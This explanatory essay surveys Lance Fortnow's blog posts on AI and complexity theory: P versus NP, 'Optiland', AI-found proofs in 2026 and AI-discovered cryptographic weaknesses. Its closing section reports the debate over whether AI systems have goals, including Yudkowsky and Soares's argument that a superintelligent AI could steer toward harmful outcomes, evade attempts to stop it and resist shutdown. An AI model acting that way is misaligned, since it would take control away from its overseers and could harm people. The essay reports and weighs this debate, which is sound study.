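# Lance Fortnow on ChatGPT and AI: his posts on the Computational Complexity blog

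## Who Fortnow is and why he compares machine learning to P = NP

Lance Fortnow (born 1963) is a computer scientist who works on computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem. He earned his doctorate at MIT in 1989 with a thesis on interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power asks a much more powerful prover random questions to establish, with high probability, that a statement is true. Two of his 1990 papers won Test of Time awards thirty years later, according to his curriculum vitae. He worked at Chicago, Northwestern and Georgia Tech before moving in 2019 to the Illinois Institute of Technology (Illinois Tech), where he was founding dean of the College of Computing from June 2020 to June 2025. He then returned to being a professor until Illinois Tech laid him off in August 2026 along with about 160 other tenured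 faculty. He founded the blog Computational Complexity in 2002, and Bill Gasarch has written it with him since 2007. On his home page in early 2026, Fortnow described himself as "rethinking the limits of computation for the AI era".

Fortnow shares the Computational Complexity blog with Bill Gasarch, so a sentence from it may be Gasarch's. The blog's feed gives authors' names and lists *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), for instance, under Fortnow's name alone. If a copy of a post has lost its byline, readers can often identify the author from the text, because Fortnow mentions "Bill", his own book or his former students, while Gasarch mentions "Lance". The subject alone is a poor guide. In January 2023, for example, Fortnow had ChatGPT write an obituary of the logician Martin Davis and emailed it to Gasarch. Gasarch then wrote the post about it (2023), in which he marked the errors, including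 a Turing Award that Davis never won, and worried about students' papers and lost jobs. Dialogues need care too. In *How will chatGPT affect Homework?* (2024), a speaker labelled LANCE reports that OpenAI's model o1 beat most of his students on a final exam, and a speaker labelled BILL boasts that his own problems will defeat it. The labels show who holds which view, but one blogger may have written both parts.

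### Easy to check, hard to find

Fortnow's writing on AI starts from the question of whether P equals NP, which he has worked on since graduate school. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *The Status of the P versus NP Problem*, Fortnow's 2009 survey in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a teacher who must split students into compatible pairs. Forty students can be paired in more than three hundred billion trillion ways, but an algorithm that Jack Edmonds published in 1965 finds a good pairing in polynomial time without checking them all, so the problem is in P.

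Now suppose the teacher wants a large group in which every student is compatible with every other. If each student is a point and a line joins every two compatible students, the result is a graph, and the group is a clique, a set of points with a line between every two. The teacher can check a proposed clique of 20 among 100 students by looking at 190 pairs. But there are about 5 × 10^20 possible groups of 20, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a clique that always works. NP is the class of problems, like this one, whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. P versus NP is the open question of whether a computer can also solve all of these problems in polynomial time.

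Clique is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook, Leonid Levin and Richard Karp developed this theory in the early 1970s. Another NP-complete problem is SAT, which asks for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. In its restricted form, 3SAT, the formula is a list of clauses, each with at most three literals (variables or their negations), and at least one literal in every clause must be true. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a proof either way.

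The survey reached far beyond the field. Northwestern Engineering reported in *Lance Fortnow's Article on Computer Science Problem Featured in NY Times* that its downloads after two days were more than ten times the magazine's usual number. The part that matters most for his later writing on AI is his sketch of a world in which P = NP and the algorithms are fast enough to use. (He set aside the possibility that P = NP but the algorithms are too slow to help.) In that world, computers could search for proofs of up to perhaps a hundred pages, so whoever proved P = NP could also collect the other Clay prizes. Scheduling and manufacturing would improve, and learning would become easy.

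Suppose we have ten thousand photographs with labels such as "cat" and "dog", and we want a short program that gives every photograph its right label. We can check a candidate quickly by running it on all the photographs, with a limit on its running time, and measuring its length. Finding a program below a given length is therefore a problem in NP. If P = NP, a computer could solve it quickly, then lower the length limit until no program fits, which would give the smallest program consistent with the data. A program that merely stored the labels would be about as long as the list of labels, so a much shorter one has to exploit some regularity in the pictures, and a regularity has a fair chance of holding for new pictures too. This is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Fortnow wrote in 2009 that applying it this way would make near-perfect vision, language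 comprehension and translation "trivial", and predictions of weather and earthquakes much better.

A later theorem strengthened the link between machine learning and P = NP. In *Complexity Year in Review 2022*, Fortnow chose as result of the year Shuichi Hirahara's proof that finding the smallest program consistent with given data is hard for NP, in a version of hardness that allows for randomness. Anyone who could always do this Occam search quickly could use random bits to solve every NP problem quickly. The neural networks of 2022 must have used something less than the exact search.

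Another post, *The Structure of Data and Machine Learning* (2022), describes what that something might be. It names no author, but it continues the argument of Fortnow's survey. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Similarly, K(S) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the members of a set of strings S. One can then describe x in two steps, by giving the set (K(S) bits) and then the position of x within it (log₂ |S| bits). The largest set for which this total is close to K(x) captures the structure in x, and the choice of x within that set is random. Japanese, for example, would be a random member of the set of natural languages. On this account, machine learning tries to recover S from examples. P = NP would make this easy in general, because one could search for a small circuit that describes S, but recent tools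 seemed to manage it without the full power of P = NP. The idea goes back to the 1970s, and the post mentions reading a paper on it in 2004, when finding S looked intractable for any interesting application.

### Optiland

When Moshe Vardi asked Fortnow to update the 2009 survey, Fortnow found that there had been little progress on the P versus NP problem, while computing had changed dramatically. The new article was *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2022). In the Computational Complexity post of the same title (2021), he wrote that computing was heading for a seemingly impossible "Optiland", where practical methods solve a large share of the hardest NP-complete problems "and yet cryptography remains unscathed". Optiland therefore has most of the practical benefits of P = NP. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) were still using the name on the blog in November 2026,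 in the title *Another Step Towards Optiland*.

Some of the benefits predate deep learning. In 2009 Fortnow reported that programs had found shortest tours through more than ten thousand cities, and that SAT solvers in competitions often settled formulas with a million variables. These programs exploit features of the instances that come up in practice, and they aren't guaranteed to perform well on the worst ones. His NP-complete examples that year included protein threading, which fits a protein's sequence onto known structures. In his review of 2022, he counted AlphaFold among the year's breakthroughs. This machine learning system from Google DeepMind mapped the structure of nearly every known protein. AlphaFold has no general method for threading, but biologists only needed a system that works on the proteins they encounter. It learned to do this from proteins whose structure was known.

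He saw a similar gain in AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. For 4-by-4 matrices it found a method that uses 47 multiplications instead of the previous best of 49, though only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In his *Alpha Tensor* post of October 2022, Fortnow was more excited by the program than by the method it found, because researchers had had few good ways to search large combinatorial spaces. He thought most new algorithms come from new approaches rather than from this kind of search, so he did not expect theorists to be out of work "anytime soon".

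A month earlier, in *Machine Learning and Complexity*, he had gone further, writing that much of what he had imagined for a world with P = NP in his 2013 book *The Golden Ticket* "is starting to happen anyway". He quoted a 2006 passage in which the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that if P = NP, anyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart and anyone who could follow a proof would be Gauss. Fortnow had just had OpenAI's image generator DALL-E paint a German castle in the style of Monet, and he asked whether AI would soon match Mozart. He added that "Gauss is going to be trickier but it's coming."

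Cryptography shows why the comparison can't be taken literally. In the RSA system, a public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can read the messages. Checking a proposed pair of primes takes one multiplication, so the search for them is a problem in NP. A practical algorithm for all of NP would find them, and would break every other public-key system in the same way. If machine learning really amounted to P = NP, it should have broken these systems as well as solving translation and vision, but in 2022 they were still secure. Lipton and Regan remarked in *Make A Trillion Dollars* (2021), a post about Fortnow's article, that breaking some positive fraction of messages could easily be enough to defeat a system. Optiland therefore needs some problems to stay hard for almost every key that someone generates, even though a great many others have become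 easy.

Readers of the blog asked how both could be true, since people can rewrite a factoring problem as a SAT formula. One commenter answered that the SAT instances people care about are easy, while the factoring instances they care about are hard. The difference has little to do with size. Another commenter noted that solvers can handle competition formulas with millions of variables, yet solving one known formula with fewer than ten thousand would amount to breaking 128-bit AES, a standard cipher. Nobody in the discussion could say exactly which feature makes such formulas hard.

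### Two of Impagliazzo's worlds at once

The name Optiland plays on a classification that the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo drew up in 1995. He described five worlds, any of which might be ours as far as anyone could prove:

- Algorithmica: P = NP, or something just as good in practice.
- Heuristica: NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, so that hard instances exist and nobody can efficiently produce them.
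- Pessiland: hard instances are easy to produce, but there are no one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), and hence almost no cryptography.
- Minicrypt: one-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not.
- Cryptomania: public-key cryptography exists, so that two people who have never met can exchange secrets over an open line.

Pessiland has neither fast algorithms nor secure codes, while Optiland, which is not on the list, has both.

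In April 2023 Fortnow spent a week at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, where Impagliazzo, also visiting, gave an informal lecture on how one might model large language models, the text-predicting networks behind ChatGPT. *My Week at Simons* (2023), Fortnow's account of the visit, complains that complexity theorists modelled randomized, parallel and quantum computation when these were new, but then drifted towards mathematics and mostly missed later changes such as cloud computing. He thought they could not ignore machine learning. In practice, he wrote, we seem to be getting the best of P = NP without losing cryptography, "simultaneously in Heuristica and Cryptomania". Impagliazzo disagreed, saying that we are not in Heuristica, at least not now, because we can still generate problems that are hard to solve. Fortnow answered that if the models do not describe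 the world we live in, it may be time to rethink them.

Impagliazzo is right about the definitions. Heuristica requires NP problems to be easy on average for every distribution of instances that an efficient program can generate, and a program that generates secure keys is a counterexample, so the two worlds exclude each other. But Fortnow was making a point about usefulness, which the reply doesn't refute. The five worlds classify universes by whether hard instances can be generated at all. They don't account for the possibility that the instances that arise in science and business are mostly easy while the ones cryptographers build on purpose are hard. Commenters on the Optiland post had described roughly this possibility. A theory of it would have to explain what distinguishes the easy instances, and Fortnow did not propose one in 2023.

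### The first posts after ChatGPT

Fortnow was comparing machine learning to P = NP before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, having introduced Optiland on the blog in December 2021. His first reaction to the chatbot, *The Future of Education is Personal* (2022), came five days after its release and did not discuss complexity theory. In it he asked what machine learning would do to education "five to ten years down the road" and guessed that it would provide individual tutors. He argued that Oxford's one-to-one teaching does not scale with human tutors but would with software, which could be endlessly patient, speak any language and reach poorer countries by text message. He admitted that something would have to replace the social side of college, and left the consequences for professors to later posts. The first commenter pointed out that Fortnow had also expected self-driving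 cars by then.

On 21 December, in his review of the year, he wrote that ChatGPT "will disrupt education and everything else", and promised to keep readers informed in 2023 "with minimal AI assistance". (Three years later the blog's annual review was the work of a language model: Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), in *2025 Year in Review*, went through 95 posts by the two bloggers.)

Over the winter break, Fortnow read the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, and posted what he called naive questions about how it encodes the position of words. He also built a search tool for the blog with help from ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. In *Meta-Complexity*, posted on 19 January 2023, he anticipated readers asking why a complexity blog had so much machine learning in it. He answered that one of the most active topics in complexity theory, the difficulty of computing how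 complex a problem is, amounts to the difficulty of finding programs, and so to learning.

He was less sure about the state of the technology. A week later, in *Back to the 90's*, he compared machine learning to the internet of the mid-1990s, when the promise was obvious but there were too many problems to use it well, and venture capital was going into companies "no matter how silly". Internet search only became good with Google's PageRank algorithm. Fortnow did not know whether the transformer was the PageRank of machine learning or whether the field still needed another trick.

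## Whether AI will settle P versus NP

In *Our Obsession with Proofs*, a May 2024 post, Fortnow doubted that we would learn much from a proof of P ≠ NP beyond what we already believe. In *The Purpose of Proofs*, posted in March 2026, he valued proofs for explaining why a theorem is true. He was less excited about Lean, a language for writing proofs in which a computer checks every step, because he wasn't sure what it adds besides certainty. He asked readers whether they would be satisfied with a Lean-checked proof of P ≠ NP that they couldn't understand.

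Three months later, on 10 June, Fortnow posted *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), about whether AI would find any proof at all. He wrote that no AI-generated proof was coming soon, and that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine, separately or working together". AI had just settled Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Fortnow was impressed but thought P versus NP was a different matter. His reasons about the limits of AI have held up much less well than his reasons about the problem itself.

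### What AI could not do in June

Fortnow saw "a huge chasm" between Erdős's combinatorial conjectures and the Clay Millennium Problems, which include P versus NP. AI crossed it within three months. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Problem about the equations of fluid flow, and Fortnow called it "an incredible accomplishment" in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and its proof has no direct bearing on how hard NP problems are. But we can no longer assume that a problem is beyond AI because it is on the Clay list.

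He had also written that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) wrote that this might be more progress in theoretical computer science in a day than in the previous three decades, but cautioned that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. That implies a list of more than 3,700 problems and at least nine failures for each success, far from the hundreds he had described earlier. But an average over thousands of problems is a poor guide to any one of them, and Fortnow added that none of the results brought a solution to P versus NP any closer.

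In June Fortnow told readers not to try a formal approach in Lean, because complexity theory is so messy to formalize. He could not get an AI to produce a full Lean proof even of the fact that P is closed under complement, which on paper only takes swapping the answers "yes" and "no". He explained the difficulty on 15 October in *Complexity and Lean* (2026), using a classic theorem about randomized algorithms. Claude could formalize the clever probabilistic part fairly easily. The harder part was a step so obvious that Fortnow had left it out of his own write-up: showing that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can evaluate a certain simple formula in polynomial time. Before he published the post, OpenAI undercut his warning by releasing a Lean proof of just the kind of theorem he was discussing. He added an update that said "so maybe ignore this whole post?"

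### What a proof would have to do

The other reasons start from the fact that a fast algorithm for clique need not look for a clique. Gasarch gave Fortnow a deliberately silly example. The algorithm writes the graph as a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever a line joins two points, and computes the table's eigenvalues, a list of numbers that standard methods find in polynomial time. It then reports a clique of size k if there are primes p and q for which the pth and qth eigenvalues differ by more than 1/k. This algorithm doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to show that it fails and that every other fast algorithm fails too. There are infinitely many of these, and nobody will ever think of most of them.

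A commenter called Patrick later objected that proving the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and that mathematicians eventually did it. He is right that a proof can rule out infinitely many candidates when it can use some structure they share. Fortnow complains that nobody has found such a structure for polynomial-time algorithms. The only way we know to handle an arbitrary one is to simulate it, which means running it step by step inside another algorithm.

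Simulation is not enough to settle P versus NP, because of a barrier called relativization. Suppose we give every computer an oracle, a black box that answers questions of one fixed kind in a single step. A proof that relies on simulation still works, since the simulating machine can pass any question to its own copy of the box. Ordinary diagonalization, which builds a problem on which each algorithm in a list makes at least one mistake, also still works. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different.

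In an example of the second kind, the box contains either one secret string or none for each length n, and the task is to find out which. A computer given the string can confirm it with one question, but without it an algorithm may have to ask about all 2^n strings. To make P and NP equal, one uses a box so powerful that being given a solution to check is no extra help. A proof of P ≠ NP that worked with every oracle would also work with this box, for which P = NP, so no such proof can exist. Hence, as Gasarch (2026) put it in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, "relativizing techniques do not suffice to resolve P versus NP".

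The relativization barrier rules out a type of proof, whether a person or an AI writes it. Techniques that get past it have existed since about 1990, and Fortnow helped to develop them. He, László Babai and Carsten Lund determined exactly which problems a verifier can settle by questioning several provers, and their proof does not relativize. So relativization explains why P versus NP is hard for everyone, but it gives no reason to think AI will be worse than people at getting past the barrier. Fortnow's broader point was that the other approaches, including circuit complexity and algebraic geometry, had "gotten bogged down well below the full power of polynomial-time".

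He suggested two easier targets and predicted that people would fail at those too. One is to show that every problem in BPP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with random bits and a small chance of error, can be solved in subexponential time without random bits. The other is to show that no algorithm solves SAT in quadratic time, which would follow from P ≠ NP and is much weaker. None of the results that Fortnow described that autumn reaches either target. The Lean proof of L = RL = BPL that embarrassed him in October removes the need for random bits, but only for computations whose memory grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and BPP allows far more memory.

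### The exponential-time hypothesis fails

Proving P ≠ NP requires a lower bound, a proof that no algorithm of a given kind can solve a problem with less than a stated amount of resources. This bound must hold for computers in general. AI's main results in complexity theory that autumn included algorithms for general computers, but the lower bounds among them held only in restricted models.

| Result (2026) | Kind | Model |
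|---|---|---|
| L = RL = BPL (October) | Algorithm | Turing machines with logarithmic memory |
| Matrix multiplication in about n^2.25 operations (October) | Algorithm | Arithmetic operations |
| Exponential-time hypothesis false (October) | Algorithm | General computers |
| VP ≠ VNP (November) | Lower bound | Algebraic circuits |
| Matrix multiplication needs about n^2.25 operations (November) | Lower bound | Arithmetic circuits |

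The exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. It holds that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3SAT on n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), posted on 28 October, Fortnow explained how OpenAI had disproved it. For formulas with n variables, m clauses and any fixed limit on the length of a clause, OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a solution exists, and even counts the solutions, in time

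(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The O hides constant factors. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent is eventually smaller than cn for any positive constant c. OpenAI also supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic published its own paper, and two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted simpler proofs.

The new bound is far from polynomial time. Ignoring polynomial factors, trying every assignment to a formula with a million variables takes 2^1,000,000 steps. With natural logarithms and the hidden constants set to 1, the new bound gives about 2^706,000. (With base-2 logarithms, which the O-notation equally permits, it gives about 2^967,000.) A cubic algorithm would take a million cubed, or about 2^60, steps. The improvement also grows very slowly with n. On the same assumptions, the exponent doesn't fall to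 half of n until n is around 10^32. ETH can therefore be false while P and NP remain different.

The speed-up doesn't extend to the rest of NP. Any NP problem can be translated into 3SAT, but the translation may add many variables. If a problem of size n became a formula with n² variables, the new algorithm would take far longer than 2^n steps, so the translation wouldn't help. Fortnow pointed out that the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2^n steps, and those for Subset Sum (whether some of a list of numbers add up to a target) roughly 2^(n/2). Subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound is far larger. Fortnow didn't expect practical gains either. A week later he predicted that no version of the algorithm would ever beat conflict-driven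 clause learning, the method that makes working SAT solvers fast by recording a new clause each time a partial assignment fails.

Theorists who had used ETH as an assumption lost more. For example, they had used it to show that finding a clique in a graph with n points takes time exponential in n. That may still be true, but their argument no longer supports it. Gasarch had just published a book with Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi that covers such results, and Fortnow called it "badly timed".

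The refutation also affects the reasons for believing P ≠ NP. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on his own reasons. One was that many people had looked for fast algorithms for SAT and failed, which he called worth noting but not mathematical evidence. He found it more compelling that a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would make every other NP problem easy too. The long record of failure counts for less after October, because people had also failed for 27 years to find an algorithm that beat ETH before one was found. His preferred reason still holds, because the new algorithm doesn't make most NP problems easier.

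### Lower bounds for weaker machines

In November AI began to prove lower bounds, the kind of result needed to show that P ≠ NP. Fortnow described the first in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), posted on 24 November, and called it "for now" the most important complexity result of the year. The result concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant without its minus signs. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of an n-by-n matrix is easy to compute, but Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem.

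Valiant then proposed studying the two with algebraic circuits, which build polynomials from variables and constants by adding and multiplying. VP is roughly the class of polynomials that circuits of polynomial size can compute, and it contains the determinant. VNP is a larger class, and the permanent is among its hardest members, so VP versus VNP is an algebraic version of P versus NP. Anthropic's Lean-checked proof shows that the permanent needs circuits of size at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), where the Ω again hides a constant. With that constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, this bound exceeds n³ only when n passes 2^27, or about 134 million. But it eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, which is enough to prove VP ≠ VNP. OpenAI also proved that VP ≠ VNP.

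Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began Geometric Complexity Theory, a research program that uses algebraic geometry to attack this problem as a step toward P versus NP. Anthropic's proof uses almost no algebraic geometry. It splits into two cases, settling one by a rank argument from linear algebra and the other by diagonalization, an old technique that cannot settle P versus NP by itself. The method matters for Fortnow's forecast because in June he had cited the lack of a viable approach as a reason to expect no proof, and AI then settled a famous problem with an approach of its own.

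The other lower bound concerns matrix multiplication. Its exponent ω is, roughly, the smallest power such that n^ω arithmetic operations suffice to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), Gasarch traced the record from 3 down to about 2.3712, where it stood in August 2026. The post also announced a video conversation between the two bloggers about OpenAI's October release. OpenAI's October algorithm lowered the record to 2.25, and Shpilka (2026) soon gave an independent account in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Many researchers still expected the answer to be 2. Maier (2026) explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that an exponent of 2 would make multiplying matrices almost as fast as writing down their entries. On 24 November OpenAI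 proved that any circuit built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

Gasarch wrote in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never considered the possibility of such a proof. Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

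Neither lower bound applies to ordinary computers, which can look at the individual bits of a number instead of only adding and multiplying. Fortnow gave an example of how much weaker algebraic circuits may be. Deciding whether some input makes a two-level circuit of AND and OR gates output "true" is NP-complete. The algebraic counterpart, deciding whether a circuit computes a nonzero polynomial, is easy for VP circuits. A nonzero polynomial of modest degree rarely equals zero at a random point, so it is enough to put in random numbers and check whether the result is zero. Even a Boolean version of VP ≠ VNP would not prove P ≠ NP, because it would concern counting solutions and would rule out only shallow circuits. Fortnow concluded that settling P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". Gasarch reported that the "good money" is on the matrix bound holding for Boolean circuits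 too, with no proof for a long time, though his own advice was "Just wait 35 days."

### The forecast in December

In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, posted on 4 November 2026, Fortnow quoted his 2022 article, in which he had described AI as a long way from being able to take one of his papers, fill in the details and verify the proof. He wrote that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself in less than five years. He had "given up predicting what AI will prove next", though he still believed that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

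There was already some evidence against that last belief. An old problem asks how many colours the plane needs if no two points one unit apart may share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a graph of 1,581 points to show that four are not enough. OpenAI later ruled out five by proving that any valid colouring with five colours would yield one with a certain regularity, and that no such regular colouring exists. Gasarch wrote in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026) that he had at first assumed OpenAI found a bigger graph. Mathematicians had studied similar colourings before, but he counted this use of them as a new approach. AI can plainly do more than search harder along familiar lines, though whether it can invent what P versus NP requires is still unknown.

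On 3 December, after the Riemann proof had brought the blog new readers, Fortnow restated his position in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). P versus NP remained open. "Even in this AI age", he still believed that P ≠ NP and that he would not see a proof in his lifetime, though he would be happy to be wrong about either. He wrote that pointing language models at the problem is like getting cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

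Fortnow's forecast was the same as in June, but he gave fewer reasons for it. He no longer cited the gap between Erdős problems and Millennium Problems, the failure rate or the trouble with Lean. He still argued that we have "no real way to understand computation", and used neural networks as his example, since proving P ≠ NP would require showing that every possible setting of a network's weights fails on clique. That is a fair description of the field, and it supports his view that a proof is not imminent. It is weaker support for "not in my lifetime", which could mean another thirty years, since he was born in 1963. Patrick argued that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow is in effect confident that people would not solve the problem in centuries. In the spring of 2026, one could also have said that nobody had a way to prove ω > 2.

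### Codes after 5 December

Fortnow would prefer P = NP, with a fast algorithm. The usual objection is that it would destroy cryptography. In the same December post, he called this objection short-term thinking, because P = NP would also help to cure diseases, "without the angst of LLMs that might rise up against us". Gasarch replied in the comments that civilization would first have to get through a period with broken codes, and that he had his doubts. A month earlier, Fortnow had asked what P = NP would let us do, besides break codes, that we couldn't already do by other means.

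By then AI had also made some progress on codes. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that each company, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. They named no algorithms, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

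Cryptography was supposed to stay secure in Fortnow's Optiland, but not every system in use is still secure. The discovery is not a step towards P = NP, however. A public-key system relies on the difficulty of one particular problem with a lot of mathematical structure, such as factoring, and a method that exploits this structure does not necessarily help with SAT. A practical algorithm for all of NP would also break the post-quantum standards, but the companies said these use different mathematics without the same weaknesses.

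If they are right, Optiland survives by switching to new cryptographic standards. Those standards have not been proven secure either. The companies wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and ETH had survived in much the same way until October. Both companies brought their own move to the new standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

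## Whether AI systems have goals, and whether they can be understood

Fortnow thinks we can't prove P ≠ NP because we have no way to understand what an arbitrary efficient program can do. He doesn't think this ignorance is a reason to fear that programs will develop goals of their own. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an AI much smarter than people would pursue goals incompatible with ours and kill us. Fortnow responded on 1 October 2025 with *Computers Don't Want*. He didn't doubt that "a crafty sentient AI hellbent on destroying humanity" could succeed, but he objected to reasoning about AI as if it had preferences.

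Fortnow thinks of computing as a Turing machine, which follows simple instructions, reads and writes memory, produces output and has no wants. Simple instructions can still lead to immensely complicated behaviour, but he warned against treating our failure to understand an algorithm as evidence that it desires something. If an AI system seems to pursue a goal, that is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". He concluded that treating computers as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". He therefore worries more about people using AI maliciously or trusting it when they shouldn't. He thinks we can reduce these risks while continuing to develop the technology.

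### What Rice's theorem rules out

Fortnow cited Rice's theorem to show how little we can know about programs. In his words, it says "we can't understand, in general, anything about a Turing machine's output" from its code. The theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 is narrower. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs, if anything, for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

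*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever print the word "attack". For any program A and input w, we can write a new program that silently runs A on w and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word if and only if A stops on w. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops on any input, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

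The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. We can still understand particular programs, and programmers often prove things about them. The theorem also doesn't cover questions we can settle by running a program for a limited number of steps, such as whether it prints "attack" within a thousand steps on a given input. A language model with fixed weights and a limit on input length has only finitely many possible inputs, so in principle one could try them all, though this is not feasible in practice. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a result on checking alignment, meaning whether an AI system acts on the values and intentions its developers or users mean it to have. Checking such a property over all inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks and undecidable for systems as general as a Turing machine.

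Fortnow is right that none of this is evidence of desire, since Rice's theorem applies to programs that sort lists as much as to hostile ones. But the theorem isn't evidence against goals either. Whether a program steers towards some outcome is a question about its behaviour, and no general method can answer it from the code. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, concluded that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture, because there is no general way to check an arbitrary model for it afterwards.

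### Wanting as steering

In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, whether or not it has feelings. This means it will "reliably steer the world toward certain sorts of outcomes" and adapt when it meets obstacles. *The Road to Wanting* gives simpler examples. A thermostat steers a little, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. Some digger wasps adapt better. A digger wasp leaves a dead cricket at the entrance of her burrow while she inspects the inside. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket away each time, one wasp repeated the inspection forty times, but a wasp from another colony caught on after two or three rounds and dragged the cricket straight in.

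On this definition, an AI could be dangerous without any inner desire, because a system that steers towards a bad outcome and gets around our attempts to stop it does the same damage with or without one. Fortnow's remark that apparent goals come from training doesn't refute this, because Yudkowsky and Soares also think they come from training. "You don't get what you train for," Soares said in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking. He compared training to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sugar and fat that kept them healthy but stopped doing so once people invented foods like Oreos.

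Readers objected to other steps. One asked whether Fortnow thought that brains do something fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, computation can produce desires, and his premise that a machine following instructions has no wants is false. Fortnow could reply that present AI systems lack whatever produces desires in brains, but he would have to argue for this from how those systems work instead of from the definition of a Turing machine. Philosophers disagree about what a system needs to have desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that many accounts of belief and desire allow language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) to have both, though accounts that require a humanlike internal make-up may not.

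Another reader asked "Lance" whether the intentional stance might be the better model for LLMs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced this idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. We can work through its program (the design stance), trace the machine's electrical state (the physical stance), or ask what move would be most rational for a player who wants to win and knows what the computer knows (the intentional stance). The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for the first two, so a human opponent did better with the third. Dennett didn't claim that the computer really had beliefs and desires, only that ascribing them worked, and that an opponent who refused to do so could expect to lose.

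This is an objection to Fortnow's last step, where he rejects metaphor in favour of mechanism. If the mechanism is too complex to work with, as he stresses, the metaphor may be our only means of prediction. But Dennett's defence depends on the predictions coming true, and a chess program's moves give no reason to predict that it will resist being switched off. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires AI systems to steer consistently in situations nobody trained them for. Whether they do is an empirical question that Fortnow's argument about Turing machines can't settle.

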